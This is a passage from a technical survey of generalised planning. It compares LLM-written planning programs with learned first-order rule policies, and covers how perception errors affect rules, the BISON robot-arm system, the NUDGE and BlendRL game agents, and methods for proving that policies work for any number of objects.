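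Across 17 domains, the best set-up with DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 82% of the test problems on average, compared with 68% for a version of Silver and colleagues' method using the same model. It wrote successful programs for Spanner in all three runs and for the blocks world, although the blocks-world tests stopped at 20 blocks. With GPT-4o, the same method solved only 7% of the blocks-world problems. A conventional planner with the same limit of 45 seconds per problem solved more, 95% over all domains. But on the problems both solved, DeepSeek's best programs were faster 97% of the time, with plans about 10% longer.

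*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) uses more informative tests. An LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a function that gives each state a number, and the policy always moves to a state with a lower number. Every state the policy can reach before the goal must therefore have a next state with a lower number. As soon as the checker finds a state without one, it sends that state and its neighbours' numbers back to the LLM.

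One early function for the blocks world failed on a problem with four blocks. Block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap the upper blocks. The function counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gives 4. Once the robot held either block, the function subtracted 1 but added 2 because the destination was still covered, which gives 5. Both possible first moves therefore appeared to lead away from the goal, and the policy stopped. The repaired function detects that the two blocks obstruct each other and adds the 2 from the start, so its value falls from 6 to 5 and the policy continues.

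Gemini needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain to pass all the small tests. The functions then solved 623 of the 900 larger competition problems within five minutes each. When the feedback reported only which problem had failed and how much the planner had searched, the resulting functions solved 412 within the same time limit. Of 2,700 runs on the larger problems, only one stopped because the condition failed. The other 830 or so unsuccessful runs ran out of time.

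The graph network with search solved 668 of the same competition's 900 problems, but it had a limit of an hour for each. Gemini's functions solved about 72 of the 90 Ferry problems and about 56 of the 90 Satellite problems. MOOSE's rules solved all the problems in both domains, with a limit of 30 minutes for each.

### Errors that small tests miss

Stein and colleagues read the programs that had solved every test problem, covering 12 domains for GPT-4o and 14 for DeepSeek. They concluded that all of these programs work on problems of any size from the same generator as the tests. Most consist of a loop over the goals, so extra objects only add passes through the loop.

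Outside the generator's habits, the GPT-4o programs had many gaps:

- The Ferry programs fail if a car is already on the ferry at the start.
- Two of the three Delivery programs fail if the robot doesn't start at the home base.
- The Hiking program follows a marked trail, and fails if the trail has a break, even when there is another way round.
- The Miconic programs work out which building a floor belongs to from its name, such as "f1-b0", and fail if the floors have other names.

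The first three errors resemble the gap in MOOSE's cake rules, which failed when the robot started in the garage. Larger tests from the same generator would never reveal them, because every test problem shares the assumption. First-order rules avoid the fourth kind of error because they contain no object names.

A wider variety of test problems would help. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026) has an LLM write programs that produce problems of a specified kind, and a separate check rejects any problem that breaks the domain's rules. A tester could ask for ferry problems that start with a car on board, for example, but would still have to think of that case first.

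### How the programs compare with first-order rules

LLMs need fewer domain-specific hints than most rule learners. NLRL needs rule templates and sometimes a predicate such as "last", and MOOSE needs a planner to solve its examples. Silver and colleagues supplied only the action descriptions, the small problems and a plan checker. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) adds a sample program for Gripper to show the required format. The LLM also has extensive general knowledge of programming. GPT-4o's successful Transport program included a standard method for finding routes, so it works on road maps of any size, which MOOSE's rules can't do.

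Python's flexibility makes general guarantees harder to prove. No theorem like MOOSE's covers every program an LLM might write, so each program needs its own proof. Stein and colleagues obtained 12 such proofs in 2026, all machine-checked. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the programs and their proofs, but people specified which problems the programs had to cover and checked the strategies beforehand. The evidence for Pereira and colleagues' functions still comes only from tests.

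Reading a program takes longer than reading two rules, but it can be just as conclusive. DeepSeek's blocks-world program has about 80 lines. Its first loop puts clear blocks on the table until no block is on another, and its second builds each goal tower from the bottom. Every pass through the first loop makes progress, so it ends with every block clear, and the second loop can always pick up the next block. This argument holds for any number of blocks. The program never checks whether a tower is already correct, a weakness that would not show up in a success rate. Given a finished tower of 100 blocks, it takes the tower apart and rebuilds it, using 396 actions where none are needed.

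Other programs are harder to follow. The final Satellite function, for instance, plans each satellite's remaining work as a sequence of steps. Pereira and colleagues concede that free-form Python is harder to interpret and verify than more restricted forms. A short list of first-order rules is easier to check than the Satellite function, though MOOSE's 167 rules for Barman may not be.

### Were the answers in the training data?

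Most of these domains have been public for decades, and LLMs were probably trained on descriptions of them and perhaps on solutions. New problems in an old domain don't remove this advantage, so researchers also change the names used in the domain.

In Silver and colleagues' experiments, most of GPT-4's programs failed when the domains used meaningless names. Such names make a domain harder both to understand and to recognise. Stein and colleagues separated the two effects by giving seven domains new but sensible names. In one, the ferry became a squirrel that carries nuts between trees. GPT-4o's average score stayed at 76%, whereas numbered names such as "action_1" reduced it to 35%. The model therefore seems to rely more on names that make sense than on familiar ones. Spanner was an exception, where the score fell from 33% to 0.

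A model may still recognise a domain by its structure. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently did so in four of the eight domains with random names, including the blocks world. It never recognised the other four, but it still solved 134 problems in them, compared with 141 with the original names. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), o4-mini's success rate on a renamed domain rose from 60% to 98% after it translated the names back into meaningful ones. A renaming test may therefore underestimate what a model can do when the model first works out what the names mean.

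Heavy is a stronger test because it is an entirely new domain. Silver and colleagues invented it for their experiments, so neither the domain nor a solution could have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 averaged 60% on it, and 100% when it wrote the code without first summarising the domain. But Heavy has a very simple solution, and one domain is too few to show how often an LLM would succeed on unfamiliar problems. Contamination affects only the estimate of that success rate, because a program that is correct for any number of blocks is correct even if the model memorised it.

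## What happens when the facts must be read from images or sensors?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the policies received their facts from a simulator or a problem file, so the facts were always right. A robot receives camera images or distance readings instead, so it needs a labelling function to turn them into facts such as on(c,b). Even a rule proved correct goes wrong if the facts are wrong. If the labelling function labels block b as clear while c is on it, the goal rule selects putting a on b, and the robot pushes a into c.

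### Turning pixels into facts

A labelling function can be a handwritten program. In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. Puebla and Doumas (2022), in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*, wrote a program that finds the ball and the paddle by their colours and shapes and calculates their centres. If the paddle is more than six pixels to the right of the ball, the program records that it is further right. If the difference is smaller, it records that the two have the same horizontal position.

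The relation's definition includes a tolerance of six pixels. On a screen with twice the resolution, six pixels would cover half the distance, so the same rules could move the paddle when it should stay still.

The form of the facts also affects learning. Puebla and Doumas gave one version of their learner three true-or-false relations (right, level and left) and another version a single three-valued relation containing the same information. With the single relation, eight of ten training runs reached an average return above 50, compared with three of ten for the separate relations. The learned rules refer to the ball and the paddle by name, so they aren't first-order rules, but a first-order learner also depends on how its relations are encoded.

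With a sharp threshold, an error of one pixel can turn a true fact into a false one. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, give each fact a probability instead. Their system, NUDGE, finds the objects in an image with an object detector. A separate function for each predicate then estimates how likely the fact is, for example by converting the distance between two objects into a probability that they are close. In one of the paper's examples, the first object is the agent with probability 0.8, the second is an enemy with probability 0.6, and the two are close with probability 0.3. If a rule for jumping over nearby enemies multiplied these values, as NLRL does, jumping would have a value of 0.144.

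In *BlendRL*, Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) describe a similar function for a submarine's oxygen supply, the sigmoid of (x − α)/γ, where x is the oxygen level from 0 to 100. With α at 10 and γ at −2 (both invented here), "the oxygen is empty" has a value of 0.95 at a level of 4, 0.5 at 10 and 0.007 at 20. A small measurement error therefore changes the value only a little.

### How labelling errors add up

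If a labelling function gets each object right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all n objects right is 0.99 to the power n. Relations such as "on" are harder, because they need a label for every ordered pair of objects. The table also assumes 99% accuracy per pair.

| Chance of being entirely correct | 3 objects | 10 objects | 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
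| Labels of all objects | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| Labels of all ordered pairs | 94% | 40% | almost 0 |
| Three particular facts | 97% | 97% | 97% |

A hundred objects form 9,900 ordered pairs, so if 1% of the pair labels were wrong, there would be about 99 errors at any moment. To label all 100 objects correctly 97% of the time, the labelling function would need an accuracy of 99.97% per object. Crowding makes this harder because objects hide one another.

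Real errors are rarely independent. If poor lighting caused all the errors at once, all the labels would be correct 99% of the time, regardless of the number of objects, and badly wrong the other 1%.

A rule that needs only a few true facts is fairly robust to perception errors. The unstacking rule needs three facts about the block it moves, so mistakes about distant blocks don't affect that move, though they can lead the policy to choose a wrong move instead. In ten towers of ten blocks, on average 0.9 of the 90 covered blocks will look clear, as will 9.9 of the ten that really are clear. A policy that chooses at random among the blocks that look clear would pick a covered one about 8% of the time, compared with about 4% for a single tower of ten blocks. This risk grows far more slowly than the chance of an error somewhere in the scene.

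Conditions about all objects do much worse. With 100 blocks, a policy with the rule "stop if all blocks are on the floor" recognises that the work is done in only 37% of its observations. It rarely stops too early, since the chance with one block still stacked is about 0.4% per observation. By the same arithmetic, a car with the rule "drive on if no object ahead is a person" would stop 63% of the time with 100 harmless objects ahead. Rewriting the rule as "brake if some object ahead is a person" doesn't help, because a single false detection still makes the car brake.

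Some of these conditions are hidden inside predicates. For example, "clear" means that no other block is on top of a given block. If the labelling function checks this by testing every other block with 99% accuracy per test, it recognises a clear block 91% of the time among ten blocks and 37% of the time among a hundred. Looking only at the space directly above the block avoids most of the problem, but the rules don't show which check is used.

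A missing fact can also be treated as either false or unknown. Planning languages usually treat unlisted facts as false, so if the labelling function misses a person, the policy acts as if nobody is there. The system in the next section treats missing facts as unknown, which prevents this mistake.

Since a rule policy reads the facts again after every action, it can recover from errors that come and go. A policy that recognises finished work in 37% of its observations needs 2.7 observations on average to recognise it. Persistent errors are more serious. If a labelling function always mistakes a certain shade of blue for green, the policy may put the blue block on the green tray every time.

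### A robot arm that follows first-order rules

*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (May 2026) introduced BISON, a robotic system that combines first-order rules with a small graph network. The rules choose an action, such as picking up a particular block, and the network turns it into movements of a simulated robot arm.

The researchers gave BISON the labelling function and a description of each action. During training, BISON applies the labelling function to a demonstration to find the moments when the facts change, then identifies the action that explains each change. This reduces a long series of arm movements to a short list of actions, from which BISON derives rules by goal regression and lifting, as MOOSE does. A labelling error could also spoil the training by adding a false action to the list or leaving out a real one.

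For the simplest task, putting every block on the goal of its own colour, BISON learned two rules:

- place(X,L) if holding(X), clear(L), goal_at(X,L)
- pick(X) if clear(X), gripperFree, goal_at(X,L)

BISON gives priority to the first rule. If a block moves away from its goal, goal_at becomes true of it again and the second rule applies to it. In a factory task where a new block arrives whenever the arm places one of the original blocks, BISON learned the same two rules and needed no others for the new blocks.

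The network has fewer than 33,000 parameters. It receives the state of the arm, the chosen action and the objects involved in that action, but not the other objects. Its input for picking up a block is therefore the same size whether there are three blocks or a hundred. This makes it easier for the network to generalise, but leaves it with no information about other blocks in the arm's way.

The researchers trained BISON on 200 successful demonstrations for each task, all with three objects, and tested it with one to ten objects. They repeated the training three times and made ten attempts at each number of objects. Each task also had a version in which objects could suddenly jump away from their goals. The table gives success rates averaged over all object counts.

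| Task | Standard version | Objects may jump away |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks: put each block on the goal of its colour | 99% | 95% |
| Factory: the same, with new blocks arriving | 97% | 62% |
| Colour: colour each block on a platform, then put it on a matching tray | 54% | 99% |
| Gacha: take blocks of random colours from a box and fill trays of the right colours | 65% | 64% |

The overall average was 79%. The Colour results are odd, because jumping objects should make the task harder. BISON used the same rules in both versions, so the difference probably comes from the networks. The researchers report that failures often arose when the arm reached situations unlike those in the demonstrations. Small movement errors can lead to such situations, where the network makes larger errors. They suggest further training by trial and error, or asking an expert for the right movement in the states the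 network actually reaches.

The rules can make up for some of these failures. After a failed grasp the same rule usually still applies, so the arm tries again. This doesn't help if the block has fallen where the arm can't reach it.

### Comparing BISON with other systems

The researchers tested BISON against graph networks, planners and two models that control robots from images and written instructions.

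One graph network received only the state of the arm and objects, while another also received the facts from the labelling function. Neither had separate rules for choosing actions. Both often did worse with more than six objects, and the project page for *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* shows such policies getting stuck with ten. The paper attributes this to limits on what graph networks can express. But the graph networks' inputs also grew with the number of objects, while the input to BISON's network stayed the same size, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of BISON's advantage came from its rules.

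The planning systems give a cleaner test. The best of them overall used the same network as BISON, with the same weights, so any difference must come from the choice of actions. It planned its actions for each problem, and planned again whenever it had no action for the current facts. It was less reliable than BISON in the Colour tasks, and it couldn't handle Gacha because its planning language can't express objects and facts that are still unknown. In the Factory task with jumping objects, two systems that planned again after failures succeeded 59% and 51% of the time, compared with BISON's 62%. The standard deviations were about 30 percentage points, so these three results are hard to tell apart.

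Neither image-based model completed any task under the test conditions. Both were versions of SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter vision-language-action model that takes images and text as input and produces robot movements. One version was trained further on 2,500 demonstrations from the original benchmark. It could place a single block, but only if the block and its goal were in the same area as in training.

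The comparison with SmolVLA is weak evidence about rules and object counts, because SmolVLA already failed with one object. It also had to interpret images, while all the other systems received processed states with object positions. A fairer test would give BISON a camera and a labelling function that sometimes makes mistakes.

In a test without vision or arm movement, BISON's rules solved problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds, while the planner LAMA struggled with a few hundred objects under a 100-second limit. The theorem behind the rules also guarantees success only at the level of facts and actions, and the researchers offer no guarantee for the network.

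Even with perfect facts and rules, a plan may fail because the robot can't carry it out. The paper rules this out with the downward refinement property, which requires every solution in terms of facts and actions to have a corresponding solution in terms of movements. For example, ten trays might stand so close together that the gripper can't fit between them. Each tray is clear and the rule for placing a block applies, but the arm can't follow it. Tests with three widely spaced trays wouldn't reveal this problem.

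### Letting a system find its own predicates

In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid supplying predicates in advance. A person demonstrates skills to a robot, names each one, and compares photographs to decide whether two situations are the same. This produces a graph of situations connected by skills. A logic solver then searches for the simplest set of predicates and actions that would produce the same graph. As few as five demonstrations of a skill can be enough.

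The person still does some of the labelling, by deciding which situations count as the same. The method also assumes that the graph is complete and error-free, which is reasonable for three blocks. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, so comparing every pair of photographs would take up to 125,250 judgements, though the system reduces this by merging equivalent situations. In practice, the predicates have to come from small examples, and they may describe those examples correctly but miss what matters in larger ones.

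### Rules for video games

NUDGE starts with predicates that people have defined and learns how to combine them. In Getout, a game in which the agent needs a key, one of its rules is:

- right(agent) if type(O1,agent), type(O2,key), not has_key(O1), on_right(O2,O1)

The agent moves right if it has no key and there is a key to its right. The rule's negative condition, "has no key", concerns only the agent, so extra objects don't make that condition less reliable.

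To find such rules, NUDGE starts with simple ones and adds conditions one at a time. It keeps the candidates whose actions most resemble those of a neural policy that already plays well, then trains their weights by trial and error. Unlike NLRL, it doesn't list every possible rule, but flaws in the neural policy can affect the search. Shindo and colleagues mention that neural agents playing Pong tend to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and fail after slight changes to the game. A search guided by such an agent would favour rules about the opponent's paddle, though a person could read those rules and reject them.

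BlendRL gives a language model, GPT-4o, a description of the game, the detectable objects and some example rules. GPT-4o then writes the predicates, the Python functions that calculate their truth values, and the rules. Training adjusts the weights of the rules. Using GPT-4o saves an expert's time, but a mistake in a function affects every image in the same way. If the function for "close" uses too small a distance, for example, the agent will notice every approaching enemy too late.

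BlendRL also trains a neural policy that works directly from pixels, because quick reactions are hard to express as rules. A third component sets the neural policy's weight, β, and the rules get a weight of 1 − β. If β is 0.8, and the probability of jumping is 0.9 under the neural policy and 0.1 under the rules, the agent jumps with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Shindo and colleagues compared BlendRL with two neural methods, DQN and PPO, and two methods that use only rules, on three Atari games. A score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches human performance.

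| Game | DQN | PPO | NLRL | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98.4 | 26.1 | 111.2 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 61.3 | 14.8 | −3.3 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 3.5 | 28.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

The rule-only methods beat both neural methods in Kangaroo but did slightly worse than random play in Seaquest, where a submarine has to avoid sharks, shoot enemies and collect divers. Combining rules with a neural policy clearly helped in all three games. But these scores come from the ordinary games and don't test generalisation to different numbers of objects.

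Delfosse and colleagues report that NUDGE works well with different starting positions and problem sizes, and Shindo and colleagues report that BlendRL is robust to changes in the games. But extra objects could still cause trouble for some of the rules. In Kangaroo, one BlendRL rule moves the player right if there is a ladder to the right on the same floor (weight 0.74), and another moves the player left if there is a ladder to the left (weight 0.72). At most one of these rules applies when each floor has one ladder, but when there is a ladder on each side of the player, both apply with almost equal weights, and the player may go back and forth unless another rule determines the move.

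Extra objects can also shift control from the rules to the neural policy. BlendRL's rules for Kangaroo give more weight to the neural policy when a monkey or a coconut is close, and to the logic rules when nothing is around. If each object has an independent 10% chance of being close, nothing is around 73% of the time with three objects and 35% with ten. The neural policy would then have the most influence in crowded scenes, which are also the least like the scenes it was trained on.

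Larger scenes also take more memory. According to Shindo and colleagues, NUDGE's memory use grows with the square of the number of objects and relations, while BlendRL's grows linearly. If the relations stayed the same, ten times as many objects would need roughly a hundred times the memory in NUDGE and ten times in BlendRL.

### The right rule with the wrong concepts

Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle have learned a poor way to choose actions. A system with a correct rule can have a less obvious fault, where its predicates don't mean what their names suggest. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and it can arise when a system learns its labelling function only from whether the final decision was right.

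Suppose a robot must press a button when exactly one lamp is lit. Someone supplies the correct rule, "press the button if lit(X) and no other lamp is lit", and the robot has to learn to tell from images which lamps are lit. Its only feedback is whether it should have pressed the button.

If the robot trains with two lamps, it can learn to read lit lamps as unlit and unlit lamps as lit. When one lamp is lit and the other is not, it still counts exactly one lit lamp. When both are lit or both are unlit, it counts zero or two and correctly does nothing. It therefore makes the right decision in all four possible states, so no amount of training with two lamps would correct the misreading.

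The mistake shows up when there is a third lamp. When one lamp is lit, the robot counts two and does nothing, and when two are lit, it counts one and presses the button. It's right in only two of the eight possible states. With ten lamps it's right in 1,004 of the 1,024 states, or 98%, because the right decision is nearly always to do nothing. But it never presses the button when it should. Someone who looked only at the average score could miss this failure, and an explanation based on the robot's facts would describe the lamps wrongly.

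BISON avoids this risk because its labelling function is provided in advance, and NUDGE and BlendRL limit it by using object detectors and separately written functions. The risk is greater in systems that train vision and rules together. Payani and Fekri wanted gradients to pass through the rules to an image-processing network, but those gradients push the network only towards concepts that lead to the right decisions.

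The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts by hand. In this example, even one photograph of a lamp marked "lit" would show that the robot has the two states reversed. More varied training also helps. Either a second task, such as ringing a bell when both lamps are lit, or training with three lamps would rule out the reversed reading without labels for single lamps.

Applying the same network to each lamp separately prevents another shortcut, in which a network that processes both lamps at once could compute the decision itself and output whatever lamp states make the rule produce it. The network can still reverse the two states, though. Training the system to redraw the image from its facts doesn't prevent this reversal either, because the reversed facts contain just as much information as the correct ones.

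Finally, developers can train several copies from different random starting weights and compare the facts they read instead of their decisions. With two lamps, some copies may read the lamps correctly and others in reverse, even though all of them press the button at the right times. This disagreement would show that the training data fit both readings of "lit", so developers would know to label that concept by hand. If all the copies learned the same reversed reading, however, the comparison would not expose the error.

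## Can a rule policy be verified for every number of objects at once?

Even with perfect facts, a policy can fail at an untested size. For example, a policy whose rules for "above" cover only distances of up to 99 links can clear a block with 5, 10 or 100 blocks but may fail with 101. Tests also cover only some of the possible arrangements at each size.

A proof can cover every number of objects at once. If the problems have no dead ends, the proof only has to show that some rule always allows a possible action until the policy reaches the goal, and that no run goes on forever. MOOSE's theorem doesn't prove this for any particular set of learned rules.

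### A proof for towers of any height

Consider a blocks world with a robot hand that holds one block at a time. The goal is for block x to be clear and the hand to be empty. Let n be the number of blocks above x, and let H be true when the hand is full. Planning researchers call such quantities features. *Learning General Policies From Examples* gives a policy with two rules:

- Pick-up rule: if H is false and n is above 0, pick up a block above x (n falls and H becomes true)
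- Put-down rule: if H is true, put the block down away from x (H becomes false and n stays the same)

The policy may take any action that changes the features as these rules specify. The only object the rules name is the x in the goal, and a program can calculate n for any number of blocks by following chains of "on".

The policy never gets stuck, because its rules allow an action in every state that isn't the goal. If the hand is full, it can put its block on the table. This adds nothing above x, so the put-down rule allows it. If the hand is empty, at least one block must be above x, or the goal would already be true. The top block of that tower is clear, so the hand can pick it up, and the pick-up rule allows that.

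Every run ends because each action lowers 2n + H by 1, where H is 1 when the hand is full and 0 when it is empty. The pick-up rule lowers n by 1 and raises H from 0 to 1. The put-down rule leaves n unchanged and lowers H from 1 to 0. The sum can't fall below 0 and equals 0 only at the goal, so the policy reaches the goal after exactly 2n + H actions, using the starting values of n and H. Starting with an empty hand, it takes 200 actions for 100 blocks above x and 202 for 101.

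The proof relies on the table having room for every block. If room were limited, the policy could get stuck holding a block.

Small changes to the rules can also break the proof. If the put-down rule allowed any effect on n, the hand could put the block back above x and pick it up again forever. An example in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (Francès, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) contains a different error. Its put-down rule also requires n to be above 0. After the hand picks up the last block above x, n is 0 and the hand is full, so neither rule applies. The stated goal includes an empty hand, so the policy stops one action short. The rules are correct if the goal is only to have nothing above x.

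### An automatic test for loops

Finding a quantity like 2n + H takes some thought, but a program can often show that a policy terminates without such a quantity. In 2011, Srivastava and colleagues introduced a termination test called Sieve for qualitative numerical problems. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, describe these as planning problems in which actions raise or lower non-negative variables by unspecified amounts. A policy can choose actions based only on whether each variable is zero or positive. The changes can't become arbitrarily small, so a variable that keeps falling and never rises must eventually reach zero.

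Sieve works on a graph with one node for each combination of conditions that the policy can distinguish. The policy for clearing x has four:

| Hand | Blocks above x | Action | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Some | Pick up | Full hand, with some or no blocks above x |
| Full | Some | Put down | Empty hand, some blocks above x |
| Full | None | Put down | Empty hand, no blocks above x |
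| Empty | None | None (goal) | |

Sieve looks for groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Here the only such group contains the two nodes with some blocks above x, one with an empty hand and one with a full hand. Sieve then looks for a variable that decreases at some step in the group and never increases within it. The pick-up action lowers n and nothing raises it, so no run can repeat that step forever, and Sieve deletes its arrow. This breaks the loop, and Sieve accepts the policy. The graph has the same four nodes however many blocks the tower has.

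Bonet and Geffner also analyse a policy with one loop inside another. It could describe a worker who opens sealed boxes, each holding at least one item, and puts the items on shelves. If there are loose items, the worker shelves one. If there are none, the worker opens a box, which lowers the number of sealed boxes and raises the number of loose items. The goal is to have no sealed boxes left.

Sieve first deletes the arrows for opening boxes, because opening a box lowers the number of sealed boxes and nothing raises it. It can't start with the arrows for shelving, because opening a box raises the number of loose items. Once the opening arrows are gone, nothing left in the loop raises that number, so Sieve deletes the shelving arrows too, and no loop remains. The worker therefore always finishes, although nobody can say in advance how many steps it will take, because a box may hold any number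 of items.

For qualitative problems, Sieve accepts a policy if and only if every run ends. For ordinary counts, every run of an accepted policy still ends, but Sieve can also reject policies whose runs all end, as *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) explains. Suppose a loop unloads two parcels from a truck and then loads one. The truck must eventually be empty, but Sieve rejects the policy because it uses only the fact that the number of parcels both falls and rises.

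### What the test leaves to a person

*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) points out that the test doesn't depend on the planning problem or on what the features mean. One check therefore covers every number of objects, but for the same reason Sieve can't determine whether an action with the required effects exists.

Francès and colleagues give an example in which a truck on a grid has to fetch a package and take it to a target square. A natural first rule is "if you are away from the package and not carrying it, reduce your distance to it". Since the distance to the target isn't in the rule, it must stay the same. But every step on an open grid changes it by one, so no step satisfies the rule and the truck never moves. Sieve would not reject these rules, because they can't loop before the package is delivered. Allowing the rule to have any effect on the distance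 to the target fixes the problem.

A person therefore still has to prove that the policy never gets stuck and, if the domain has dead ends, that it avoids them.

A program can do more of the verification if someone describes the whole problem, including its actions, in qualitative form. Bonet and Geffner prove that a policy solves such a problem exactly when it terminates and the goal remains reachable from every state it visits. A program can check both conditions on the same small graph, but someone must still show that the description is right. In the description for clearing x, an empty hand can always reduce the number of blocks above x if there are any. The proof by hand used the same fact about towers.

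An automatic answer is possible because the description is vague. An algorithm can decide whether a qualitative problem has a solution, but no algorithm can do this for all planning problems with exact counters.

### Policies learned from five blocks and proved for any number

Francès and colleagues' program learns both the features and the rules. It generates between 188 and 1,896 candidate features, such as the number of blocks above x or the distance to the nearest package, from a domain's predicates. It also lists every state that can arise in a few small training problems. A solver then searches for the simplest set of features that can separate good moves from bad ones in all those states. The program needs no example plans. The policy it learns may take up to twice as many moves as the shortest solution.

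| Task | Largest training problem | Features | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a block | 5 blocks | 3 | 3 |
| Put one block on another | 5 blocks | 5 | 7 |
| Blocks world, any arrangement | 5 blocks | 3 | 1 |
| Gripper | 4 balls | 3 | 4 |
| Collect rewards on a grid | 5 × 5 squares | 2 | 2 |
| Deliver packages on a grid | 4 × 4 squares | 4 | 6 |
| Visit every square | 3 × 3 squares | 2 | 1 |
| Miconic (lift) | 4 passengers, 7 floors | 4 | 5 |
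| Spanner | 6 locations, 10 spanners | 3 | 2 |

Francès and colleagues proved by hand that eight of the nine learned policies work for problems of any size. They give only an informal argument for the ninth, Spanner, because the worker can reach a dead end by leaving a needed spanner behind in the one-way corridor. The policy avoids this by never letting the worker leave a place that still has a spanner.

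The proof for the full blocks world is the most impressive, since the goal can be any arrangement that gives every block a position. In this version, one action moves a block directly from one place to another. The policy has a single rule with four alternative effects, which together allow moving misplaced blocks to the table and building the goal towers from the bottom. A block is misplaced if it, or any block beneath it, is not in its goal position.

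The policy always has a move while any block is misplaced. If a misplaced block is off the table, every block above it is misplaced too, so the top block of that tower can go to the table. If all the misplaced blocks are on the table, at least one of them can move to its goal position, because that position is clear and everything beneath it is already correct.

Francès and colleagues show that the policy terminates by using two counts, the number of misplaced blocks and the number of blocks off the table. Moving a misplaced block to the table lowers the off-table count without raising the misplaced count. Moving a block to its final position on a tower raises the off-table count but lowers the misplaced count. Each move therefore either lowers the misplaced count or leaves it unchanged and lowers the off-table count. Because both counts are whole numbers that can't be negative, this can't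 continue for ever.

The policy also solved all 100 test problems with 10 to 30 blocks. But the proof is much stronger evidence, because it also covers problems with more than 30 blocks.

### Larger training problems, but fewer proofs

Listing every state limits training to small problems. *Learning General Policies From Examples* describes a program that learns from a planner's solutions instead. When the policy gets stuck on a training problem, the program gets a good move from the planner for that state and adds it to the examples. When the policy enters a dead end, the program adds the last move as an example to avoid. The program could therefore train on blocks-world problems with ten blocks, which have millions of reachable states, and consider more than 200,000 candidate features.

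The program also builds termination into the learning. It orders the features so that each one must stop changing once the features before it have stopped. In the Gripper domain, where a robot carries balls from room A to room B, the paper gives these rules:

- If there are balls in room A, pick one up.
- If the robot is holding balls, drop one without adding to the balls in room A.
- If the robot is in room A and holding a ball, go to room B.
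- If the robot is in room B and holding nothing, go to room A.

No rule raises the number of balls in room A, so that number can change only finitely often. After its last change, the number of balls in the robot's hands can only fall. Once that number also stops changing, the robot can change rooms at most once more, because it moves only to B when holding a ball and only to A when holding nothing. This check is weaker than Sieve, but it avoids listing every combination of feature values, of which there could be 32,768 for the paper's largest policy, which has 15 features.

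The program found policies for 20 of 34 domains, and for 14 of those it needed only one plan in its final training set. On three other domains, it ran out of time after 12 hours. In the remaining 11, some necessary move changed none of the candidate features, which the paper attributes mostly to the two-variable limit of its feature language.

None of the 20 policies can loop, whatever the size of the problem. But the paper relies on tests to check whether they get stuck on problems larger than those used in training. It reports such tests for 14 policies. Thirteen solved every problem, while the policy for Childsnack, the sandwich-making domain, solved only 41.7%.

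Not all of the perfect scores show that the rules are complete. The full blocks-world policy was trained on problems with ten blocks and tested on problems with 20 to 45. In some states it allowed no action, and the program had to search for a short sequence of actions that produced a change the rules allowed. Its 24 rules are also harder to check by hand than the one-rule policy that Francès and colleagues proved correct for a version of blocks world without a robot hand.

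### When actions can fail

All these proofs assume that actions are deterministic. If one pick-up in ten fails, 2n + H no longer falls at every step, and a run could go on forever, although with probability 0. It is then more useful to ask how likely the policy is to reach the goal within a given number of steps.

Model checking verifies such properties automatically. Most model checkers list every state, which quickly becomes impossible as objects are added. Yang, Raskin and De Raedt (2021), in *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs*, instead use descriptions that contain variables to group states. Their program works backwards from the goal by regression, much as Gretton and Thiébaux's learner does, and attaches a probability to each description.

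Suppose the goal is to have block a on block b, and a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing. If a and b are clear and a is on some other block Z, the goal can be reached in one step with probability 0.9. With two steps, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The same description covers every state in which those facts hold, so the program doesn't have to consider the other blocks one by one.

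The number of descriptions grows as the property becomes more complicated. To find the chance that a is on b after one step, the program compared 12 combinations of conditions and actions and kept six. Adding the requirement that c stay on d until then gave 35 combinations, also for one step.

Yang and colleagues prove that their problem is decidable even with infinitely many objects, but only if the number of objects in any one state is limited. In their example, an agent can swap blocks from an infinite supply, but the table never holds more than a fixed number at once. The proof therefore covers infinitely many different blocks, but not towers of unlimited height. Without such a limit, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

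The program's results are also reliable only for properties with a fixed limit on the number of steps. Such a property can't express that a policy eventually clears every tower, because if the limit is 50 moves, no policy can clear a block with 51 others above it. For properties without a step limit, the program stops when its probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, it could stop too early on a task that has a 0.001 chance of success at each step, even though repeated attempts are certain to succeed eventually. Yang and colleagues report that the approximation is precise in practice.

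The program calculates the highest probability that any policy could achieve, but a particular learned policy may do much worse, even if that maximum is 0.99. A maximum of 0.4 does show that no policy can meet a requirement of 0.9. To verify one policy, the program would have to consider only the actions that policy takes.

### Can anyone verify a neural policy at every size?

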